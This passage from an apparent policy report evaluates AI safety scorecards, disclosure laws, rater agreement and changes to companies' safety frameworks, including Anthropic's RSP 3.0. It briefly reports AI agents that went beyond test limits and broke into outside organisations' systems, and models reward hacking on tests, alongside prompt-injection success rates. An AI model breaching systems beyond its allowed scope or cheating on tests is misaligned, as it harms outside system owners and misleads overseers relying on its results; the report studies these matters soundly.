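The transparency index provides the best evidence that this works. In 2024, when companies first submitted their own reports, each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. New information accounted for about half the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer received. Some of it only clarified the record. For example, several companies explained that they did not use human labour to create training data.

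The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2025, after Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial scores. The companies corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The models had already been released, so the companies gained these points almost entirely through correspondence, though a few of the changes came from the researchers applying their rules more consistently. The researchers acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put into the process.

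When a company raises its score by disclosing more, a transparency index has succeeded, because the public learns something new. The same increase is a problem for a safety scorecard, because the grade may reflect a document rather than a practice. A company that hires two people to deal with scorecards could improve its grades on much of the first column of the table of indicators without changing how it tests or releases models.

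The AI Safety Index includes plenty of advice on what companies should disclose. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to improve its information sharing by completing the survey, publishing more in its model card and signing the EU's code of practice. By the following July Meta had completed the survey and published a long report on the risks of Muse Spark, but had not signed the code. The report describes real tests, but nobody outside Meta can tell how many of them the company was already running when it published less.

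Pledges take even less effort than reports. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published a safety framework by June 2026. They still received some credit for signing, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic.

Self-assessment also makes it hard to separate what companies do from what they disclose. The grading sheet lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress. Its source for Anthropic is the company's own survey answer. Anthropic and Meta may be further ahead, or OpenAI and Google DeepMind may define "implemented" more strictly.

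### Laws that change what companies publish

Four sets of rules affect disclosure whether or not competition changes. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers extracts from all of them.

| Rules | Date | What they make available |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Published July 2025; the legal duties that it helps companies meet began in August 2025 | Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on their tests, their model's intended behaviour and its system prompt |
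| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A public safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar summaries for each new model |
| Illinois's Senate Bill 315 | Among the state laws that the institute listed in July 2026 as in force or due to take effect | Similar summaries, plus a requirement for independent audits |

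The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state laws place these duties on large frontier developers, so small companies may not have to publish anything.

The California law took effect between the evidence dates of the last two editions of the Index. American companies therefore had a legal reason to publish more in the July 2026 edition, even if their precautions were the same or worse. The institute connects the two, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The average grade also rose most in the Safety Frameworks domain. The law may have caused part of that rise, and the rise may have offset a decline elsewhere in the overall score.

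If the institute keeps to two editions a year, New York's law will probably cause a similar break in 2027. Any chart of the scores should mark both dates. A published framework also becomes less informative after each date, because readers can no longer tell whether the company chose to publish it or had to.

Much of the information the European code requires goes to a regulator, the AI Office, so a company can disclose a great deal without graders seeing any change. The code is also voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

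China's rules create a similar gap between what regulators know and what the public knows. Companies there must file their algorithms with the authorities and carry out security assessments before releasing a service. But these filings probably don't contain the missing tests for biological weapons, since the institute found no binding national rules on frontier risks.

Competition may also affect disclosure, because a company may stop publishing details that could help its rivals. Proving this would show that competition makes companies more secretive, which harms the public, but not that it makes them take fewer precautions.

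### A separate measure of disclosure

Scorecards could deal with much of this by scoring disclosure separately. Graders would record "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each of a fixed list of factual questions about safety practice, such as "Did outsiders test the model before any internal use?" At present, an honest "no" and an unanswered question can both lead to a low grade, even though an unanswered question doesn't show what the company does.

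Suppose that graders ask 20 such questions about Larkfield.

| | Yes | No | Unknown | Disclosure | Possible number of precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 12 | 4 | 4 | 80% | 12 to 16 |
| Second year | 9 | 1 | 10 | 50% | 9 to 19 |

Disclosure is the share of questions with a known answer, whether good or bad. The last column shows the result if every unknown answer is "no", then if every one is "yes". A scorecard that counts only confirmed precautions would show a fall from 12 to 9, but Larkfield could have dropped seven precautions or added seven.

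The totals would prove erosion only if the two years' ranges did not overlap. For that, Larkfield would have to answer "no" to at least nine questions in the second year, which would leave it with at most 11 precautions, compared with at least 12 before. Individual questions are often more useful, because a change from "yes" to "no" on any one of them means the company has stopped doing something, however many other answers are missing.

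Using the share of "yes" among the known answers instead could mislead, because companies are more likely to publish flattering answers. Larkfield's share rises from 75% to 90%, but this share can rise simply because a company has stopped admitting its failures.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index could serve as a control for changes in disclosure. If a company's safety score fell while its transparency score stayed the same, lower disclosure would be a less likely cause. If both fell, a reader could not tell whether the company was doing less on safety or only disclosing less. Eight of the nine companies in the July 2026 Index also appear in the 2025 transparency index. The exception is Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which did not reply to the researchers.

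Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gained at least 0.45 points in the AI Safety Index between its December 2024 and December 2025 editions. All four lost points in the transparency index between its 2024 and 2025 editions. Taken at face value, this means that greater overall openness did not cause the rise in safety scores. But both indexes changed their methods, and a company can disclose more about its safety tests while disclosing less about its training data.

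A better control would use only the indicators related to safety, which are about 20 of the 100 and include those on risk evaluations, safeguards against model theft, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Researchers would need to keep these indicators fixed and score them on the same evidence dates as the safety scorecard. The 2025 transparency index covers the flagship models that companies had in May 2025, so it can't explain why safety scores fell in the first half of 2026. It also shares several subjects with the AI Safety Index, such as bug bounties and system prompts. Researchers should remove the shared subjects from the safety score before comparing the two, or the same missing document will lower both.

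### What only an audit could settle

A separate measure of disclosure would show how much is unknown, but it would not supply the missing facts. Some facts about safety exist only in a company's internal records, including how many hours staff spent on testing, which worrying results the company left out of its reports, how well it protects its model weights, and whether anyone overruled a safety team that wanted to delay a launch. An auditor could establish these facts by reading test logs, budgets and internal messages, and interviewing the people involved.

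On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an outside party to assess their safety practices. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, Anthropic and OpenAI had also recently said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access".

Such access could settle much more than a survey can, but it will improve scorecards only if the results become public. Under the accord, the outside assessors report to a committee of the company's board. A company could commission a thorough assessment, learn that it had cut its testing by a third, and publish nothing. Graders would learn only that an assessment had taken place, and they might award a point for that.

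An auditor who starts in late 2026 and looks only at current practice won't learn whether a company used to be more careful. To detect erosion, the auditor would also need to go back to the records for models released in 2024 and 2025 and count the staff hours, the tests completed, and the days between the final safety result and the launch for each model. Companies may not keep those records for long, so a requirement to preserve them would be useful even before anyone agrees on who should do the auditing.

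## Checking the scores against each other and against company conduct

Until companies publish audits, a reader can check a scorecard against other scorecards and against what later becomes known about the companies' conduct.

### How far the raters agree

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI paper mentioned earlier, scored the frameworks that companies had published by October 2025. The paper's title and figures vary slightly between versions. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its December 2025 edition on 8 November, so the two sets of scores describe almost the same moment. Five companies appear in both.

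| Company | SaferAI | Rank | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 2.67 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.31 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | 1.10 | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 2.08 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 1.17 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, square the differences in rank and add them up, which gives 0 + 0 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. With n companies, the correlation is

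1 − 6 × 6 / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 36 / (5 × 24) = 0.7

This much agreement could be chance. Of the 120 ways to order five companies, 14 match SaferAI's order at least this well, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time.

The result also depends on tiny differences in scores. Meta was 0.07 points behind xAI in the Index. If Meta had scored 0.08 points more, the correlation would have been 0.9, and if SaferAI had also put Google DeepMind just ahead of Meta, the correlation would have been 1. Meta did overtake xAI in the July 2026 edition, so SaferAI's 2025 scores have a correlation of 0.9 with that edition.

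Nearly all the agreement comes from the top two places. Among Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI alone, the December correlation is −0.5. Three companies are far too few to prove that the raters disagree, but the comparison gives no reason to trust either rater's order below second place.

Meta is the main exception. AI Lab Watch gave it 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the Index also put Meta well behind. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only what a company commits to in its framework, while the other raters also count safety research and model cards. Meta describes in more detail than Google DeepMind how its models could cause a catastrophe and how it will monitor them after release. Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary wording, such as a promise that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

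The Index supports this explanation. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- for their frameworks, but a C+ and a D+ for Risk Assessment. Meta's grade is much closer to Google DeepMind's when graders look at the same kind of document that SaferAI looks at.

Raters could rank companies in the same order and still disagree about whether each one is improving, and the claim about competition concerns change over time. Google DeepMind's revision of its framework in September 2025 led Stelling and colleagues to lower several of its marks, partly because the new text allowed the company to justify a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. Yet the company's overall score in the Index rose from 1.76 to 2.08 between the July and December 2025 editions. Both raters may be right, since they were measuring different things, but someone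 who read only SaferAI's paper would have reached the opposite conclusion about the company's progress from someone who read only the Index.

### Evidence that the raters share

Two scorecards can agree because they are both right or because they share sources. The Future of Life Institute bases the four indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain on SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings. For the indicator on safety research, the institute's staff started from AI Lab Watch's list and added newer work and companies missing from it. The institute's reviewers still decide the grades.

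Suppose SaferAI's researchers overlook a paragraph in Meta's framework. The institute's reviewers may never see that paragraph either, and Meta could lose marks on both scorecards. A reader would then think two experts had independently found the same weakness.

With even weights, these borrowed parts make up 5/24 of the Index's overall score, or about 21%. A rough test of their influence is to leave out Safety Frameworks and average each company's other five letter grades. For July 2026, this gives 2.52 for Anthropic, 2.06 for OpenAI, 1.94 for Google DeepMind, 0.92 for Meta and 0.34 for xAI. The order doesn't change, so the SaferAI material probably doesn't explain why the two rankings are similar. The institute uses AI Lab Watch's list in Existential Safety, and leaving out that grade too doesn't change the order.

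All the raters rely heavily on documents that the companies wrote, and this test can't correct for that. A company with a large policy staff may therefore do well with every rater.

### Agreement between graders of the same scorecard

A scorecard's reliability is how closely its graders agree when they judge the same evidence. Outsiders cannot measure this for the AI Safety Index because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. They can only work out how much disagreement among graders would matter.

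Suppose that five reviewers grade each domain, and that their grades typically differ from the average by 0.7 points, or about two grade steps. The typical error is then

0.7 / √5 = 0.31 for a domain

0.31 / √6 = 0.13 for the overall score

0.13 × √2 = 0.18 for the change between two editions

A change usually has to be about twice the typical error to stand out clearly, which here means 0.36 points. Only xAI and DeepSeek changed by more than that between the last two editions. The 0.7 figure is invented, and the calculation treats every grade as independent. A reviewer who is strict in every domain would make the error in the overall score larger, but if the same reviewer is equally strict in the next edition, the error in the change would be smaller.

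SaferAI publishes its marks, so comparing versions of its paper provides an unplanned test of their reliability. OpenAI gets 39% for risk governance in one table of marks but 35% in both the results and the discussion of a later text, although both marks appear to be for the same framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025. A lower mark for involving outside auditors, 50% instead of 75%, accounts for 2.5 of the four points. OpenAI's total stayed at 33% because its mark for risk analysis rose by three points.

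The changes need not be mistakes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a 25% mark and a 50% mark is not always sharp and that "reasonable evaluators might disagree". Their later text also gives the peer ceiling as 54%, the figure their weights imply. But if one team can change a company's score in a dimension by four points without new evidence, readers can infer little about the company from a change of that size between editions.

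### Two tools from other fields

Investors have had a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental and social records. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ratings of six agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement (how an agency judges a company on a given subject), 38% to scope (which subjects it rates) and 6% to weight (how much each subject counts).

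The same division is useful for AI scorecards. Most of the disagreement about Meta seems to come from scope, but weight matters too. In SaferAI's ratings, Google DeepMind beats Meta in only one dimension, risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. If that dimension counted for 40% of the total and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. No weights could put xAI ahead of Anthropic, because Anthropic scores at least as high in all four dimensions. A reader can therefore trust Anthropic's lead over xAI more than Meta's lead over Google DeepMind.

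Berg and his co-authors also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company tended to rate it well on everything. Reviewers of AI companies might do the same. For example, a reviewer who admires Anthropic's research might grade its whistleblowing policy a little more generously. The six domain grades would then contain less independent information than they seem to.

The other tool comes from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project that measures how democratic countries are. Several experts answer each question about a country, and one may call "mostly free" what another calls "somewhat free". To find out how strict each expert is, V-Dem asks them to rate short descriptions of invented countries. Some experts also rate real countries outside their speciality. V-Dem uses these shared cases in a statistical model to put the answers on a common scale, and publishes a range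 of uncertainty with each estimate.

A file on an invented company such as Larkfield could reveal differences between reviewers in the same edition of the AI Safety Index, as well as grading drift between editions. Suppose one reviewer gives Larkfield a B for risk assessment, another gives it a C, and both give OpenAI a C+. The reviewers disagree about OpenAI despite giving it the same grade, because the first ranks it below Larkfield and the second, who grades more strictly, ranks it above.

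One invented company would not be enough, since a reviewer might be strict about outside testing and lenient about governance. Three or four short cases for each domain would work better. Grading them would take reviewers much less time than grading nine real companies.

### The raters' interests

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies and also campaigns for regulations that would cover them. In 2023 it published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. It also organised the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, and now scores companies on whether they endorse it. According to Axios, Max Tegmark used the release of the July 2026 grades to say that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", a claim that low grades help support.

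The superintelligence indicator has little effect on the scores, but it hurts the scorecard's credibility. A company can reasonably believe that it should take great care with powerful AI and that a ban would be a mistake, but it would still do worse on this indicator.

The institute's main safeguard is that outsiders do the grading. It says it chose them partly because they had no conflicts of interest. It also publishes the evidence and the companies' survey answers, so critics can check whether its staff left out anything favourable to a company. But graders with no financial interest can still have strong views on AI safety. David Krueger, for example, initiated a 2022–23 effort that became a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur leads a group that campaigns for regulation. Robert Trager regularly advises both governments and industry. The institute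 does not hide any of this, and experts without opinions on AI safety would be hard to find.

Others worry that graders are too kind. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Anthropic's leadership is roughly the only funder of the AI safety field, which discourages researchers from criticising the company. This is a sweeping claim, and the Center was leading a public statement against Anthropic at the time. The Center also supplies one of the nine indicators in the Index's Current Harms domain. If the claim is true, Anthropic's first place deserves some suspicion, although the July 2026 reviewers did criticise the company harshly for weakening its pause commitment.

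SaferAI has a more specific interest. It derived its criteria from an earlier risk management paper by some of its own researchers, and it helped G42 write its framework. A company that gets help from the people who wrote the test should do well on it, even if everyone is honest. G42 has the industry's highest score for having a management committee on risk, at 90%, followed by Meta at 25%. Excluding G42's score on that criterion alone would lower the peer ceiling by about one point. SaferAI discloses its role, and it lowered G42's governance score from 42% to 38% between versions, which is at least not a sign of favouritism.

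Companies have an interest in disputing a bad grade. Mistral would benefit if people accepted its complaint that the Index penalises open-weight models, but the complaint could still be right. A good safeguard would be to show each company the evidence about it before grading and publish the company's corrections, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does with its initial scores.

The raters' views matter most to the claim about competition if they cause grading drift. The institute's reviewers may well have become more alarmed in a year when AI systems became much more capable. If they graded the same practices more harshly as a result, the lower scores would be hard to distinguish from a real erosion of safety.

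### Whether companies keep their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting their model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

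The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each company and indicator, they looked for company documents showing that it had done what it promised. They scored the company 1 on that indicator if the documents were sufficient, and 0 if they were insufficient or the search found nothing.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, took the top six places: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

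Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had deliberately disclosed about themselves, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. If a journalist had proved that a company broke one of its commitments, the company's score would not have changed. The study therefore mostly measures whether companies published evidence of keeping their promises. Its results fit the scorecards fairly well, with OpenAI and Anthropic again near the top, but it is a less independent check on them than it looks.

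Companies had promised to protect their model weights by investing in cybersecurity, watching for insider threats and limiting staff access. The average score on these promises was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got 0%. With three indicators per company, that means 8 points out of a possible 48, all earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Some of the other companies may protect their weights well but keep quiet about it, because details could help a thief. Some hardly develop models, so the commitment makes little sense for them. The researchers point out both problems and note that companies had not promised to publish this information, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company that scores 0% has therefore failed to show compliance, but has not necessarily broken its promise.

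The study is also limited as evidence about competition. It covers one period, so it can't show whether companies became more or less faithful to their commitments. It also can't show what they would have done without the commitments, and many would have tested their models anyway.

### xAI and Grok 4

A single documented case can be more informative than an average. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August.

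This is fairly clear evidence of a gap between promise and conduct, which makes it a specific test of the Index. The July 2025 edition could not have covered it, because it used evidence only up to 24 June. In the December edition, xAI's overall score fell only slightly, from 1.23 to 1.17, and its Risk Assessment grade rose from F to D.

The institute had reason to give xAI a better grade, since the company had shared more about its risk assessments by then. But the sequence shows a weakness in using scores to track conduct. A company can break a promise just before a release, when it matters most, and recover the points by publishing something later. Because the score describes what graders can see on the evidence date, it doesn't record what was missing on the day people started using the model.

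A test of whether competition leads to shortcuts should therefore record when each safety document was published as well as whether it exists. A model card published weeks after a model's release is still useful to outsiders, but nobody could have used it to argue for delaying that release.

### Incidents after the June 2026 evidence date

Incidents that became public between July and September 2026 can test the July 2026 grades more fairly, because the reviewers didn't know about them. The institute now has an indicator for safety incidents, so the next edition's scores will partly depend on these events and can't be used to predict them.

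OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond the limits of a test and broken into the systems of outside organisations. These two companies have the highest scores in both the Index and SaferAI's ratings. If a higher score meant a lower chance of a serious incident, they would have been the least likely of the nine to have one.

The domain grades seem to fit company conduct better than the ranking does. In Existential Safety, which covers how companies monitor and control their own models, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and Meta an F. It had also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before employees started using a model widely. Someone who read the grades and this advice would have expected trouble before release. But this is an easy test to pass, because no company got better than a D+ and an incident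 at any of them would seem to confirm the grades.

The main objection to using incidents this way is that the leading companies test more and disclose more. The number of incidents that the public hears about is roughly

tests and uses × share that go wrong × share that the company notices × share that it discloses

Suppose that Larkfield runs 1,000 risky tests, while a less careful rival runs 200.

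| | Larkfield | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share that go wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Share of those that the company notices | 80% | 40% |
| Share of those that it discloses | 100% | 25% |
| Incidents that the public hears about | 8 | 1 |

Larkfield's tests go wrong a fifth as often, but it appears to have eight times as many incidents. So finding no comparable incident reports from Google DeepMind or Meta could mean that they have better controls, run fewer risky tests, monitor less or are more secretive.

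The objection is a good one, but it doesn't fully excuse the companies. A company that runs more dangerous tests needs stronger barriers around them, and its low failure rate doesn't help the owner of a system that its agent has broken into. If OpenAI and Anthropic have more known incidents because they disclose more, disclosure may also have raised their scores. Anyone who discounts the incidents for that reason can't then take the scores at face value.

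Separating incidents by who discovered them helps, because a company's openness matters less when the victim, a journalist or a government finds out first. Readers can also compare how long each company took to notice an incident, stop it and tell the people affected. These times are some evidence of a company's precautions, even if its number of incidents isn't.

Testing the models avoids part of the disclosure problem, because the tester doesn't have to wait for a company to report anything. Gray Swan's tracker, as iAfrica reported, covers reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results roughly match the top and bottom of the scorecards. But two other Google models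 did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. The attacks succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

Testers have interests too. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, but it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Its tests, like the benchmarks in the Index, don't measure a company's precautions.

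The incidents of 2026 also show only that some barriers were missing or too weak that year. They count as safety erosion only if the same company previously had better barriers or used the same ones more carefully. The barriers may always have been inadequate, with earlier models not capable enough to get past them.

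## Recording changes to individual safety commitments

An overall score combines so many commitments that it can hide the loss of any one of them. Anyone checking whether companies are backing away from their promises can instead compare each version of a safety framework with the one before and record every change, with its date and the company's reason. Stelling and colleagues did part of this in 2025, when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them.

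### How to code a revision

1. Collect every version of the framework with its date, and any other policy to which the company might have moved a commitment.
2. Split each version into single commitments. Each should contain one action and the condition that triggers it, such as "if a model can do X, we will not release it until safeguard Y is ready".
3. Mark the most important commitments in the old version before reading the new one. Anyone who chooses them afterwards will be tempted to pick the ones that the company dropped.
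4. Match the commitments across versions and give each change one of the four codes below.
5. Copy the company's stated reason or write "none given", and note whether the new text or the reason mentions competitors.
6. Ask a second person to code the same two versions separately, and publish how often the two coders agreed. It helps to remove the dates first, so that a coder who expects erosion doesn't know which version is newer.

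| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Added | The old version had nothing on the subject |
| Strengthened | The company promises more, or in terms that outsiders can check more easily |
| Weakened | A promise remains, but with a softer verb, a narrower scope or less detail |
| Removed | Nothing remains that the company could break |

Here is a sample record for xAI's promise to let an external red team (outside specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards.

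| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company and versions | xAI, February 2025 and August 2025 |
| Old commitment | External red teams will test the safeguards |
| New text | "we may also provide vetted and qualified external red teams" with unredacted publications |
| Code | Removed |
| Stated reason | None given |
| Competitors mentioned | No |

Stelling and colleagues call this commitment "weakened", but they also write that no commitment to external testing of safeguards remains, so it counts as "removed" under the definitions above. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit xAI with a fairly firm commitment to expert red-teaming. Inconsistencies like these are a good reason to code from the frameworks themselves and to use two coders.

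### xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025

xAI also made its language more discretionary. In February it wrote what it "would" do, and in August it wrote "may" throughout. It had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately", for instance, but the final version has only "we may notify". Together, the changes cost xAI marks on five of SaferAI's criteria: outside checks on deployment safeguards, outside replication of tests, external audit, escalation procedures and information sharing.

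The February version was a draft, so xAI could fairly reply that it had not yet promised anything. But for six months the draft was the only text outsiders could judge the company against, and xAI released Grok 4 during that time. Stelling and colleagues warn that unexplained changes may matter more when they are made close to a major release.

Google DeepMind's changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework mostly removed detail. In the second row, a "safety case" is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable.

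| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Criterion that lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Four kinds of evidence, including misuse incidents and further testing | "Post-market monitoring" | Checking that safeguards still work |
| Safety cases | Google DeepMind will update them | They "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Checking that safeguards still work |
| Capability thresholds | Two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks; AI research at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | One cyber definition; AI research faster than "historical rates" | Capability thresholds; risk tolerance |
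| Competitors | No provision | The company may justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors | Risk tolerance |
| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" | Advisory committee |

Even after these losses, Google DeepMind scored 75% for checking that its safeguards still work, the highest of the twelve companies. Readers could not tell from the score that the company had previously promised more.

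Only one of the five changes mentions competitors, and none came with a clear justification. Vaguer thresholds would help a company rushing to release a model, because outsiders would find it harder to prove that the model had crossed one. But a company might also drop a numerical benchmark after finding that it measured danger badly.

Stelling and colleagues list only changes that lowered a company's score, so their tables are not complete records. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind's updates with adding coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use, although METR reports that version 3.0 already covered manipulation and misalignment. Someone who coded only the losses would conclude that the revision weakened the company's commitments, but it may have covered more areas in less depth.

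### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic published the first safety framework, and many other companies modelled theirs on it. From September 2023, the framework set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic called the framework a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without protections that kept risks acceptable.

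The pause commitment always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic extended the exception to cover any rival that passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards while urging the US government to act.

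Anthropic's list of notable changes in version 2.0 omits the wider exception. Anyone relying on the company's changelog could therefore date this competitor clause to 2026, sixteen months too late.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what the company recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological misuse are in the first group, while security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models is now only a recommendation.

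A conditional version of the pause remains in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
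| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic does not promise to delay in the situation where race pressure is greatest, a close race with a careless rival. If it went ahead partly because rivals' models were already dangerous, it would have to explain this in a Risk Report, a new type of document it will publish every three to six months. If that argument played a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the report. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

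#### The company's reasons

In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So competition could have caused the change without any particular rival release triggering it.

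One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gives for the new version is that tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not prove that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Another reason is a political climate that favours growth and competitiveness over regulation.

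Anthropic's third reason is that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. It cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". But a pause is meant to last until the safeguards exist, so if they are impossible now, that is a reason to drop the commitment only if the disadvantages of waiting are too great. Anthropic says they are too great because rivals would move ahead, so its technical argument depends on its argument about competition.

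#### Critics and defenders

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to support it on balance. They mainly argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it won't follow in practice. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and they had already thought it unlikely to pause. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rule discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt costly safeguards or pause. Under version 3.0, it can admit that a model is dangerous without having to pause.

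They still see a real loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious and could have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release will not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic mostly assesses itself, because the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

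Williams and Freund would have liked more commitments that do not depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff working on safety goals or board approval before the company releases its most capable models. They think these would cost relatively little, so competition is a weak explanation for their absence.

The Future of Life Institute was less forgiving and told Anthropic to reverse the change. Stelling and colleagues mention version 3.0 only briefly. They note that Anthropic explained its changes publicly and at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind made theirs without comment.

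#### The changes as a record

The table codes ten of the changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. An affirmative case is a written argument that the company has reduced a model's risks to an acceptable level.

| Commitment | Code | Main stated reason | Competitors mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Removed as a general promise | Others might not pause | Yes |
| Security against theft by governments | Removed as a company promise | One company may be unable to achieve it alone | Yes |
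| Affirmative case for a model that can replace a junior AI researcher | Removed | None specific to this change | No |
| Safeguards set out two capability levels ahead | Weakened | Fixed lists are "overly rigid" | No |
| Coverage of nuclear and radiological weapons | Removed | None given | No |
| Regular Risk Reports, including on some internal models | Added | An earlier report proved useful | No |
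| Published roadmap of safety goals | Added, but not binding | Ambitious, achievable goals spur action | No |
| Outside review of some Risk Reports | Added | Outside judgments should carry weight | No |
| Effort to match rivals' better safeguards | Added | May help avoid a race to the bottom | Yes |
| Board and Trust approval for arguments based on rivals' risk | Added | None given | Yes |

The table has five losses and five gains, but this does not mean the policy is as strong as before. The pause commitment gave many of the other promises their force, while the roadmap contains goals that Anthropic can miss without breaking a commitment. The count also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. Counting the Risk Reports' frequency, content and coverage of internal models separately would produce a majority of gains.

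The entry on nuclear weapons shows why a coder needs to check a company's other policies. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic dropped the subject from this policy without explanation. But the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet lists nuclear threats among the risks in a separate document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, so the company still addressed them there.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

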